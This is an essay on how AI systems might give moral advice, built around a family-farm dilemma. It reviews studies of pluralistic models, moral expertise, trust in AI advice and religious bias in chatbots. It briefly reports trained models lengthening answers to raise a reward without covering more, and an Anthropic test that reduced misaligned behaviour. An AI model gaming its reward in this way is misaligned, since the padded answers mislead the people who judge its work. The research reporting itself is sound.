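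The summariser also left out many of the communities' comments. On average, only 51.2% were reflected in even one sentence of the final reply. Comments from the social media models were included more often (57.7%) than those from the news models (44.7%). About a third of the sentences in the replies matched no community's comment, because the summariser had added them. If the daughter read that "some people" regard a lease as a betrayal, she could not tell whether this came from a community or from the summariser. The models in the study are several generations old, and a current one would probably leave out less. An advisor could also let her open the original comments.

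The design makes it easy to add a missing community, because developers can train one more small model and leave the rest alone.

### Training one model to cover the range

Running seven models for every reply is slow and expensive. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to each give several perspectives without being asked. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

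The training data came from Value Kaleidoscope. Fu and colleagues found that more than half of the situations (16,123 of 31,028) listed at least one perspective twice in different words. They removed the repeats and, where only three or four perspectives remained, had another language model write more. This gave them 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each.

The models first learned from examples to list their perspectives and then summarise them. In the next stage, each answer earned

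reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

An answer's coverage depends on how many of the perspectives in the data it matches. A program compares perspectives by meaning and pairs each one in the answer with at most one in the data, so a vague sentence cannot count as a match for several.

Suppose the data contained five perspectives on the farm, and a model listed five distinct ones, three of which matched. Covering three of the five earns 1.2 points, and full marks for uniqueness and format bring the total to 1.7 out of 2. If two of the model's perspectives made the same point, its uniqueness score would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. When Fu and colleagues left out this small penalty, the answers kept getting longer without covering more.

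The researchers compared the trained models with two other systems. One was Modular Pluralism, this time with the newer Qwen3-14B as its summariser, and the other was GPT-5.4, which they explicitly told to give several perspectives. They ran the comparison first on held-out situations from their own data, then on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, which checks replies against opinions that people wrote themselves.

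| System | Own test (0–100) | Adjusted OvertonBench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Both models that Fu and colleagues trained beat far larger systems on the team's own test. But the team had rewarded them for matching the same kind of perspectives that the test used, and GPT-4 had written nearly all of these. On a second test, which used people's own opinions, GPT-5.4 came first. The smaller Qwen model fell behind Modular Pluralism, but the larger one stayed ahead of it, so it did learn something in training that carries over. Part of the two models' advantage on the first test is probably skill at reproducing GPT-4's descriptions of what people think.

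### Why adding up scores is not deliberation

All three systems collect perspectives, but none asks the daughter a question. Yaacov thinks scoring systems also lack this kind of questioning. He criticises two that merge perspectives, Dognin and colleagues' aggregator and AMULED. He argues that every option in a real dilemma is morally troubling, and that thinking it over often reveals facts that change what the dilemma is about. A system that applies weights from earlier cases may then fail because it "misunderstood what it was scoring in the first place".

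For example, a program might score selling the farm very low on keeping the promise. If someone asked why the father wanted the promise, the daughter might remember that he was afraid a developer would build on the land. A sale to a neighbour who would go on farming it would then look different from a sale to the highest bidder, and the original score would fit neither. Yaacov also objects that AMULED's scores only affect how a system pursues its goal and cannot lead it to reject the goal. Launching a weather balloon is a good goal, but not if every launch site would destroy a village's only source of clean water.

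A defender of scoring can reply that the program should score the options again when it learns something new. Yaacov's own design comes close to this. It weighs the reasons at the end and picks the option with the strongest support, and he even allows credences to serve as the weights. His argument therefore counts against scoring options before anyone has examined them and against scores that come without reasons people can check, but not against weighing itself.

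Yaacov's system would begin by excluding arguments below a "moral threshold", such as those for discriminating against a religious minority. Someone has to set that threshold, and others will dispute the choice. For example, Yaacov would exclude a refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million, which a strict deontologist would defend. The system would then draw a rough moral map of who is affected and what is in conflict, and add to it by asking questions.

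Next, it would look for a way out of the conflict. Yaacov takes three from the philosopher Daniel Statman. Integration meets every claim sufficiently, as when a robot nurse gives one patient a quiet fan instead of opening a window that would chill another. Compromise meets each claim in part. Compensation sets one claim aside but fully makes up for the loss. The system moves on to weighing the remaining reasons and choosing only if all three fail. Even then, the losing claim may still require a response, such as an apology.

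Yaacov describes this as a conceptual sketch and has not built it. The full process ends in a decision, but an advisor could stop one step earlier and show the user the map.

### Finding options that nobody mentioned

If the daughter had thought only of selling or keeping the farm, an advisor that laid out just those two options would have left out the lease. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested whether language models can supply such missing options. They collected 307 dilemmas with two options each. About half came from film plots and concerned people who needed advice, and the rest concerned decisions that an AI system might face. Each dilemma then got two more options: a compromise that kept something important from both sides, and one that reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a person whom the original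 options ignored.

Five people judged each dilemma. They chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, whether a person (60.4%) or GPT-5 (62.2%) had written them. Fifteen language models chose an added option, on average, 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which could explain some of the gap, but people's choices hardly differed between the sets. An advisor that both writes and ranks options may therefore favour the ones that sound like a language model, and could put the daughter's own idea near the bottom of the list. Laying out the options without ranking them avoids part of this problem.

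The models wrote good options. When raters compared pairs of compromises, GPT-5's won 58% of the time and those by human writers 29%. For reframed options, the figures were 68% and 24%. GPT-5's advantage mostly disappeared when raters judged the feasibility of reframed options. It won 44% of those comparisons and the human writers 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 59% and Qwen 3.5 won 34%. All of these models now have successors, but an ingenious option can still be impractical, whoever writes it. The human writers had graduate training but knew only a short description of each case. Someone who knows the situation, such as the daughter's aunt, who knows the neighbours and the price of land, might well do better.

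Nobody carried out any of the options, so the ratings reflect only how the options read. More options are also not always welcome. In the advice dilemmas about safety and security, people and models rarely chose either added option, and Choi and colleagues suggest that both preferred a more decisive response. The brother's illness might be such a case if he needs treatment within days.

### A map for the farm

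Before drawing the map, the advisor should ask what the treatment costs and when the bills are due, what the lease would bring in, what exactly the daughter promised, and what her brother wants. Suppose the lease would cover most of the bills, there are a few months to find the money, and the brother has not yet said what he wants. The map could then look like this:

| Option | Reasons for it | What it costs | What she may still owe |
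|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the farm | It pays for all the treatment, and her father would probably have wanted his son to get it | She breaks her word to someone who can no longer release her, and the family loses the land | An honest explanation to the relatives |
| Keep the farm | She keeps her word, and the family keeps its gathering place | Her brother may go without treatment or into debt | Help for him from her own time and savings |
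| Lease part of it | It raises most of the money without a sale | Some of the bill remains, and the tenant might leave | The rest of the money |
| Sell to a cousin who would farm it | It pays for treatment and keeps the land in the family | She still breaks the promise as she made it, and the price may be lower | An explanation to the relatives, and care that the terms protect the land |
| Ask the whole family to share the cost | Her brother and the others help decide, and the farm may be safe | It takes time, and a refusal could cause a quarrel | Repayment, if the relatives lend the money |

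The fourth option is a compromise, and the fifth no longer treats the problem as hers alone. The last column follows Yaacov's point that a claim can still hold after a decision goes against it.

The table does not assign a theory to each option, since no theory leads automatically to a single option. If she wanted to know how a Confucian or a utilitarian would see a particular row, the advisor could add that underneath.

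A table like this can still push her towards one option. She may take the first row as the default, or assume that the option with the most reasons is the best. The advisor can vary the order, keep the rows about equally long and merge reasons that are essentially the same. It can also invite her to cross out options and add her own. It should not hide a fact to seem neutral. If a new tenant offered enough to cover the whole bill, the advisor should tell her plainly that the main objection to leasing no longer applies.

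## The case for giving one answer

If a new tenant's rent did cover the whole bill, a table of five options would be an odd reply to the daughter. The lease would pay for the treatment and keep the land in the family, and every other option would mean giving up more for little in return. People who favour a single answer believe that many moral questions are like this once someone has gathered the facts, and that an advisor that can tell which option is best should say so.

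### What a map leaves undone

*Artificial moral experts* (Rodríguez-López and Rueda, 2023) argues that people exaggerate how much moral philosophers disagree. Philosophers who start from different theories often reach the same conclusion, and some of their remaining disputes are about facts. An advisor that lists each theory's view separately can make a question look more open than it is.

A map of options may also fail to help the people who most need advice. Rodríguez-López and Rueda say people have good reason to seek advice when their usual rules conflict, when a situation is so new that no rule clearly applies, or when they are too involved or upset to trust their own judgment. The daughter's rules conflict, and she can hardly be impartial about her father and brother. If she receives only a map of options, she must still decide using the judgment she had reason to distrust.

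A map also makes it easy to find excuses. Suppose the daughter has for years wanted to give up farming. According to the first row of the table, her father would probably have wanted his son to get treatment, so she can sell and tell her relatives, and herself, that she did it for her brother. If the advisor had recommended the lease, she could still sell, but she would have to explain why she rejected the advice.

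Finally, declining to judge is itself a moral stance. If an engineer asks whether to report a manager who falsifies safety tests, and the advisor gives the reasons for and against in equal detail, it presents silence as a respectable choice. The advisor's designers also make a judgment when they decide which options are worth including.

This last argument is strong against an advisor that never gives a verdict. It is weaker in the farm case, where several options may be defensible and a map would show the daughter that. But it is hard to tell such cases from those in which an even-handed answer creates false balance.

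### Klincewicz's argument

Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, developed the point about excuses into an argument against advisors that work from the user's own values. He was criticizing a 2015 design by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen. The user weights each value on a list, such as fairness, helping others or keeping promises, from 0 to 1. The software scores every possible action on each value, from 1 if the action fully upholds it to −1 if it fully compromises it. It then suggests the action with the best weighted scores.

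Klincewicz imagines John, a white American raised among racists, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John has given fairness and helping others the highest weight, so the software advises him to report the officer, but he does nothing. Although he believes he cares a great deal about fairness, he doesn't think it applies to Chinese people. Klincewicz concludes that an advisor has to play a normative role, telling people what they ought to do even when this conflicts with their values.

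Klincewicz's own advisor would answer "should I report this?" with yes or no and then give reasons. It could argue from Kant, utilitarianism, Rawls's theory of justice or all three, perhaps choosing the one closest to John's outlook. Klincewicz therefore uses several perspectives as different ways to argue for one conclusion. He expects John would probably still refuse, but John could no longer pretend that his racism was compatible with morality. He would have to act on the reasons, reject them openly or knowingly hold contradictory beliefs.

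Klincewicz considers the objection that this is paternalistic, since a person's racism can be central to who he thinks he is. He replies that persuasion, unlike coercion, leaves the decision to John. He also distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation, such as burying people in so much relevant information that they cannot think clearly. But he also wants designers to take advantage of the fact that people sometimes trust machines more than they should. This fits badly with his reply, because if John changed his behaviour out of excessive trust, the arguments would not have persuaded him.

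Volkman and Gabriels think Klincewicz overstates the problem of bad values. They argue that requiring people to be consistent and well informed is already a minimal moral commitment, and that it helps anyone who fails to live up to their own ideals. This requirement would be useless only to people who are not on any path to improvement, and for them Klincewicz's advisor would be one more oracle to obey.

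An appeal to consistency might still work on John. An assistant that only asked questions could ask him why he thinks fairness doesn't apply to Chinese people, and he might have no answer. If he did have one, someone would need to tell him he was wrong, but Volkman and Gabriels's mentors could do that too. A Stoic, a Confucian and a utilitarian would presumably all condemn the abuse, and their agreement might impress him more than one machine's verdict. So John's case is a good argument against neutral advisors, but not against advisors with several perspectives. Because Klincewicz's example has an obvious answer, it doesn't show what an advisor should do when the mentors disagree, as they do about the farm.

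### Whether there are moral experts

A verdict is worth more if it comes from an expert. In the 1970s Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have a good claim to be moral experts because they know the theories and concepts, can argue well, and have more time than most people to gather facts and think. Julia Driver distinguishes people who judge well, people who act well and people who understand the nature of morality well. An advisor mainly needs to judge well, so it would not matter that a chatbot has no record of acting well.

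Rodríguez-López and Rueda answer four objections to the idea of moral expertise. The first is that morality contains no objective truths for an expert to know. They reply that film critics and economists also make value judgments, and people still recognise some of them as experts because they support those judgments well. The second is that moral philosophers disagree, but so do experts in other fields. The third is that every normal adult is already competent in morality. Even if so, they reply, some people can be better at it than others. The fourth is that people should make their own moral decisions. They reply that people can consult a moral expert without giving up the right to decide, as patients do when they consult doctors.

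In their reply about disagreement, Rodríguez-López and Rueda concede something to the other side by adding that people should consult more than one expert, as they do in medicine and law. Their definition of an expert also includes someone who only helps others see what they have good reason to do, so their defence of expertise doesn't require experts to give verdicts.

Experts are also hard to identify, since nobody licenses them. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest checking how often a supposed expert has been right, or how well people who followed the expert's advice have fared. The first check is open to Volkman and Gabriels's objection to oracles, and the second takes years when the daughter has only months. She can still judge the arguments, so she has a reason to want them along with the verdict.

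### Taking someone else's word

It may be bad to accept an expert's moral verdict on trust, even if the verdict is true. The philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat, hears from a reliable friend that eating it is wrong, and simply believes her. Nobody would object if Eleanor took her friend's word for the time of a train, but many people feel that something is missing when she does the same with a moral question. Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why the act is wrong.

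Other philosophers defend deferring to people with better moral judgment. Paulina Sliwa points out that people often rely on a friend's moral advice when they are unsure or know they are biased, and that they are right to do so. David Enoch argues that refusing to defer can be selfish. If someone else is more likely to be right and a mistake would hurt other people, anyone who insists on working out the answer alone puts those people at risk for the sake of a personal moral achievement.

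Enoch's argument has some force in the farm case, because the brother would suffer most from a mistake. But it applies only if the advisor is more likely to be right than the daughter, which is hard to establish for a question about a promise to the dead. Hills's objection applies mainly to verdicts without reasons. A chatbot can explain its verdict, and a daughter who grasps the explanation gains some of the understanding that Eleanor lacks. Experiments on how verdicts change people's judgments can test whether people grasp the reasons or just adopt the conclusion.

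### How people rate AI advice before and after seeing it

The dispute over expertise matters little if nobody will accept moral advice from a machine. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested this at the Wharton School in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They took 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. GPT-4 answered them after seeing one of Appiah's replies as an example of style.

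In a 2023 pilot, lay people, business students and a panel of academics and clergy rated the advice without knowing who had written it. They found both sources about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The academics and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time, but that group was too small to show a reliable preference.

The main experiment had 642 participants, all lay people, in three groups. Each participant saw five of the dilemmas.

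| Group | What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|---|
| 219 people | The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| 211 people | The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with sources named | 46.8% |
| 212 people | The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with sources hidden | 53.7% |

Support for the AI was thus 19.4 percentage points higher among people who had read the advice. The experiment compared different people, so it did not show anyone changing their mind. The first group also answered a different question. They said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT, while the other groups said which advice was more useful to the reader. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this change in wording may explain part of the difference. The second and third groups answered the same question, so the 6.9-point gap between them is better evidence that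 people rate advice lower because it comes from a machine. That gap may be smaller than the true effect, because some people in the third group could have guessed the source. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants could tell whether a person or a language model had written a justification more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time.

In four of the experiment's 20 dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after reading the advice. In those four, Appiah gave clear directions and GPT-4 was more abstract, which suggests that people value being told what to do, at least sometimes. However, the experiment did not compare verdicts with maps of options, and the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards. The four dilemmas were also less emotional than the rest, with questions such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear.

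People's ratings also cannot establish that the advice was right. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that Appiah explained the ratings by saying the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". An average may be what most readers want to hear. Terwiesch was enthusiastic about a different use of AI, which is to ask it how a liberal, a conservative or the pope would deal with the same dilemma.

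### Seeing what matters and what is missing

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that researchers pay too much attention to verdicts when they test moral competence. They surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral abilities. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the answers with some standard of correctness. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

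Nearly all the studies also used tidy cases that included little beyond the morally relevant details. According to Snoswell and colleagues, selecting those details in advance does 99% of the work for the model. A real user might tell the advisor about the funeral, the tractor, a quarrel with a cousin and a letter from the hospital, in no particular order. A competent advisor would notice that the letter gives a payment deadline and that nobody has said what the brother wants. If an advisor couldn't pick out what matters and notice what is missing, both its verdicts and its maps would be unreliable.

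Snoswell and colleagues don't think most difficult moral questions have one answer that everyone must accept. They would judge an advisor by whether it gives reasonable verdicts, can justify them, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. An advisor could recommend the lease and meet this standard without claiming that anyone who sold would be wrong.

Their survey included no experiments, but all three belong to a team that ran two. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with lay people. Everyone answered the same questions about a case: what matters morally, how much, why, what follows, and what else they would need to know. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers in pairs without being told who had written them. On 12 tidy cases from earlier studies, no model did worse than the lay people on any question,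 and four did better at identifying what mattered.

The researchers then wrote 12 new cases with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. The gaps were modest. The team estimated that a lay person's answer would beat Claude's about 59% of the time and DeepSeek's about 53%. The models were not significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini was better than lay people at identifying missing information.

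Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and they did no better than lay people on any question. This is awkward for Singer, but lay people did the judging and may not have recognised expert work. The researchers had also picked the best of several lay answers for each case, which made the lay answers harder to beat.

All six models are now out of date, and later models seem harder to distract. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 1,000 cases with and without distractions such as emotional stories or unrelated conversations. Each model listed the moral considerations in both versions, and the researchers measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated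 cases. Distracted models often listed more or fewer considerations, but the content stayed much the same. This doesn't show that the lists were right, because a model that gave the same vague list for every version of a case would also look stable. The test didn't cover missing information.

Working towards a verdict can help an advisor decide what to ask. A question is most useful if its answer could change the recommendation. If the advisor favours the lease, it should ask whether the hospital wants full payment in advance, because a yes might make selling the better choice. It doesn't need to ask how many acres the farm has unless that affects the rent.

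### Between a verdict and a map

An advisor can recommend something and still show the daughter that people disagree. Suppose again that the lease would cover most but not all of the bills.

One design adds a statement of confidence to the verdict. The advisor might say, "Lease part of the farm. I am about 72% confident that this is best." The figure could come from a 90% chance that the tenant will stay and an 80% chance that leasing is best if he does, assuming it is not best if he leaves (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). Separate figures would be more useful to the daughter, because she can reduce the doubt about the tenant by asking for a longer contract. The moral figure is also harder to check, because nobody can count how often promises to the dead turn out to be binding the way forecasters can count how often tenants leave. An advisor may do better to say in words which moral question it finds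 difficult.

Another design gives the verdict along with the best argument against it, as some courts publish a minority opinion with their judgment. The advisor could say, "Lease part of the farm. The best argument against this is that your brother may need the full sum before treatment can start. If he does, sell." The daughter gets a clear recommendation, the main reason to doubt it and a fact that would settle the matter. If she sells for some other reason, she knows that she has gone against the advice, which is what Klincewicz wanted for John. But the advisor presents only one dissent. A strict deontologist would object instead that even a lease betrays what the father asked for, and the daughter might never hear that objection.

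The third design is a conditional verdict, which recommends different options for different priorities. Klincewicz rejected Savulescu and Maslen's scheme of weights, but it is a convenient way to work one out. Suppose the three options get these scores:

| Option | Brother's health | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 1 | −1 |
| Keep | −0.8 | 1 |
| Lease | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If both values have a weight of 1, leasing totals 1.0, keeping 0.2 and selling 0. Selling scores highest only if health has more than 3.5 times the weight of the promise, and keeping scores highest only if the promise has more than about 2.3 times the weight of health. The advisor could say, "If the promise matters far more to you than your brother's health, keeping the farm is best. If his health matters far more, selling is best. If neither matters far more, leasing is best." This is more useful than a map to someone who knows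 her priorities, and the advisor doesn't have to choose them for her.

A conditional verdict works only if the advisor is steerable, and only 13 of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested for that. It is also the easiest of the three designs to abuse. A daughter who wants to sell can read the three sentences and then decide that health matters far more to her. The advisor can make this harder by asking about her priorities before it shows which choice each one supports. That would not have helped with John, who stated admirable priorities and then decided that they did not apply.

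## Which traditions are included, and whether they are represented fairly

The conditional verdict on the farm is based only on the brother's health and the promise. Someone has to decide which other perspectives the advisor can draw on and how it portrays them.

### Rules for admission

Suppose the father raised his children in the Greek Orthodox Church. The daughter no longer attends, her brother has become a Bahá'í, and an Indigenous nation regards the land as ancestral. The advisor's builder could use at least five rules to choose perspectives for her, and they would produce very different lists.

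| A perspective gets in if | Likely to get in | Likely to stay out |
|---|---|---|
| philosophers take it seriously | Utilitarianism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics | The nation's teaching, if it lives mainly in stories and ceremonies |
| it has many adherents | Orthodox Christianity | The Bahá'í Faith, the nation, and moral theories, which have no members to count |
| the user's community holds it | Orthodox Christianity, or the secular outlook of her friends | Most views she has not already heard |
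| its representatives took part in a consultation | Whichever groups the builder invited | Groups without clergy, scholars or contacts |
| the people who hold it will bear the consequences | Her brother's faith, her relatives' faith, the nation's claim | Theories that nobody involved believes |

Takeshita and colleagues built their program from utilitarianism, duty and virtue, which they chose for their philosophical standing. This standard excludes slogans and prejudices, because a perspective needs arguments that critics have tested. But traditions taught through stories and ceremonies rarely qualify until a philosopher restates them. Thaddeus Metz, for example, presented Ubuntu as a moral theory. Ubuntu is a southern African ethic in which people become fully human through their relationships with others. A philosopher who restates a tradition also decides which parts of it to include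 in the theory.

Choosing traditions by their number of adherents, which looks democratic, gives different results depending on the population counted. Orthodox Christians number more than 200 million worldwide but make up only about 1% of adults in the United States. Some members also disagree with their religion's teaching, such as the many Catholics who use contraception.

An advisor that draws on the user's community can suggest things she could actually do among the people she lives with. But it has to know which community that is, and the daughter could reasonably name the church, her secular friends or both. This approach would also have left John's racism unchallenged in Klincewicz's example.

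Developers can consult people who know a tradition from the inside, but those who accept an invitation may not speak for members who disagree with them. For example, if a church ordains only men, a developer who consults only its clergy will not hear from any women.

A rule that selects traditions by their members' stake in a decision is the most likely to include the Indigenous nation, which may be small and have no contact with the builder. However, people who are badly hurt by a decision are not necessarily right about it. Some of those affected, such as farm animals or people not yet born, have no tradition.

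An advisor that talks to one person can choose which traditions to include without relying on a single rule. It can ask that person which communities matter to them and whom their decision will affect, then draw on those perspectives and at least one outside perspective that challenges them. The number of people who hold each perspective matters more when a company has to choose defaults for millions of users who have told it nothing about themselves.

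### How AI companies choose

In 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", as quoted in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026). Taken literally, an average can be a view that nobody holds. If half of humanity thought a promise to the dead binds absolutely and half thought it lapses at death, the average view would be that it half binds. Altman's "or whatever" suggests he meant something looser, such as staying close to what most people think. ChatGPT would then hardly ever express the moral outlook of a nation of five thousand people.

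Anthropic has consulted people from several religious traditions. About 15 Christian thinkers met with the company in late March 2026 to discuss Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behavior, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. A meeting in late April included participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Sikhism, Mormonism and the Greek Orthodox Church. Personal contacts influenced who came. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names.

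In a May statement, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic said it had met with more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but did not list them. It wanted to learn how good character forms, and hoped to use what it learned in Claude's constitution, training and tests. It did not want to align Claude with any single tradition.

The statement describes one experiment in detail. After a session with scholars of neuroscience and character, researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a brief reminder of its ethical commitments, and misaligned behaviour became markedly rarer in several internal tests. They had not yet worked out how much of this was due to the reminder and how much to pausing to use the tool. The experiment concerns Claude's own conduct, and Anthropic gave no example of a Sikh or an Orthodox Christian who would now get different advice.

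The privacy of the meetings has drawn criticism. Elizabeth Dias of *The New York Times*, in an article that ran in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), reported that many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, and that the company insisted on keeping key aspects of many conversations confidential. She found that the meetings were also meant to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious. In *The Metaphysics of AI*, Bordoloi (2026) calls the consultations secret and suspects a hidden agenda.

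Swami Sarvapriyananda, who heads the Vedanta Society of New York, described his visit in a public talk in June, and Dias interviewed 20 of the thinkers involved as well as Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who led the effort, so "secret" is too strong a word for the consultation. Companies also have ordinary reasons to protect unpublished research. But confidentiality makes a consultation a weaker way to represent anyone. Bordoloi names a Sikh participant, the human rights advocate Simran Stuelpnagel, but other Sikhs have no public record of what Anthropic heard about their ethics or what it did as a result, so they can't correct any errors.

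Several participants defend the company. Green told Scientific American that the effort seemed sincere to him and was not "ethics washing". Business Report (2026) quotes Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that a year earlier she would not have said Anthropic "cares about religious ethics". In Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), another participant describes leaving convinced that these traditions have a key role to play. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, would rather look at what executives do and what their business model rewards than ask whether they mean what they say. Her standard is more useful here because a sincere company can still portray a tradition badly. Green recalled that people at his meeting wondered what to do with the information they now had.

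### Whether a religion is a rule book

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that such consultations can work as the companies seem to expect. He told ABC News that people conventionally think of a religion as a rule book from which an outsider could copy the moral principles. This view comes from scriptural religion, in practice usually Judaism, Christianity and Islam, so an AI company that collects principles will favour those faiths. It will also distort religions that their followers do not see mainly as systems of ethics, because it separates their moral ideas from the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways people live by them.

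Ubuntu illustrates the problem. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Metz's account describes everyone sitting together until they reach a solution, so that no majority outvotes a minority. It also mentions neighbours helping one another with the harvest, punishment that aims at reconciliation, and the moral value of ritual and custom. A builder could reduce this to the principle "value relationships" and give it some seats in a moral parliament. But an Ubuntu delegate would object to the parliament because it decides by vote. The daughter would learn more from advice to call her relatives together and keep talking than from a score for the lease.

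Participants' accounts partly answer Keane's criticism. Sullivan found the discussion at Anthropic rigorous and compared the company's culture to that of a good college campus. However, the participants at her meeting were all Christians, from different denominations, and Keane thinks the method suits that kind of tradition. Kadous (2026), a Muslim who attended an Anthropic event, called every faith tradition "an alignment technology", meaning a way of keeping people pointed at what matters over a whole lifetime. Keane could accept much of this description, despite its engineering language, because it treats religion as a lifelong discipline rather than a set of rules. Anthropic can also point out that it asked how character forms rather than for a list of principles. In remarks at the Vatican that Anthropic published, Olah asked religious communities to keep working on these questions themselves.

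Sikhs, Hindus and Buddhists also have scriptures, so Keane is imprecise when he equates scripture with the three Abrahamic religions. His objection is still hard to avoid, because even a language model given no list of principles learns about a tradition mostly from what people have written about it.

### Uneven encouragement to convert

An advisor that includes a religion can still favour or disfavour it. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* with questions about conversion. A simulated user told a model that they had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted its thoughts. The researchers paired 14 religious categories, including atheists and agnostics, in both directions, so they could compare a Catholic drawn to Buddhism with a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism. They put all 182 resulting questions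 to 20 models.

GPT-5.4 then rated each of the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people rated 28 of the answers as a check, and in 88% of comparisons GPT-5.4 came within one point of their consensus. For each religion, the researchers calculated

directional preference = average score for joining it − average score for leaving it

On average the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model encouraged someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it encouraged someone to join were 67% lower. Models rarely advocated outright and usually influenced the user through emphasis, for instance by suggesting a visit to one community's services or dwelling on the drawbacks of joining another. When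 a Catholic felt drawn to agnosticism, Llama 4 Maverick suggested exploring the doubts through prayer and scripture.

The models disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Buddhism averaged almost even only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two others strongly disfavoured it. For nine of the 14 categories, fewer than three quarters of the models leaned the same way, for or against. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while all the others tended to encourage it. Grok 4.20 treated religions the most unevenly. So a user's choice of chatbot could affect whether she hears more about the attractions of Buddhism or its difficulties. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that developers' later training causes much of the difference between models, since even models that learned from similar text differ so much.

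The measure also exaggerates how many religions the models prefer. Every answer counts once as joining a religion and once as leaving another, so the 14 preferences must add up to zero. If the models only warned people against becoming Jehovah's Witnesses, the other 13 categories would all look slightly favoured.

Encouraging conversion to every religion equally is not obviously the right standard, because some religions do not seek converts and some are much harder to leave than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. A good advisor should mention such harm if it is real, but it would be unfair to stay silent about another group that treats former members the same way. Israelsen and colleagues take no position on whether models should support or question conversions, and say that the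 asymmetries are not necessarily bias. To find out, researchers would have to compare religions that match on facts such as how they treat people who leave.

To choose religions for their study, Israelsen and colleagues started from the categories in a large Pew survey of Americans, then added other world religions and some minority ones. They left out Eastern Orthodoxy so that Christian groups would not dominate the comparison, although it has more members than the Jewish, Sikh, Bahá'í, Latter-day Saint and Jehovah's Witness categories combined. They acknowledge that tribal and folk religions are also missing. The study's questions included no personal history. Most of the models tested have since had successors, so the rankings may already be out of date.

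### Religion missing from everyday advice

Favouritism matters only when religion comes up, and it usually does not. In a companion study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions to 27 models about matters such as grief, forgiveness, marriage and honesty. None of the questions mentioned religion. Most came from real chatbot conversations, and the rest came from the researchers and their partners in religious communities. An answer earned full credit if it mentioned a religion, a practice such as prayer or meditation, or a figure such as a rabbi or imam, and only about 8% of answers did.

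The researchers also surveyed 1,125 people in the United States from 14 religious categories, including people with no particular religion. Each respondent read ten questions and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would expect the answer to refer to religion. The average rating was around 3, or "maybe". More religious respondents gave higher ratings, but even non-religious respondents saw some relevance. Wingate and colleagues call the shortfall "omissive bias", a failure to mention a relevant perspective.

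The direction of this result is believable, but its size is not a fair estimate. The researchers kept only the 150 of 343 survey questions with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' behaviour. They had already selected all 343 from chatbot conversations where religion was likely to matter to a good answer. The survey also asked what people would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, who may know each other's faith, rather than what they would want from a chatbot.

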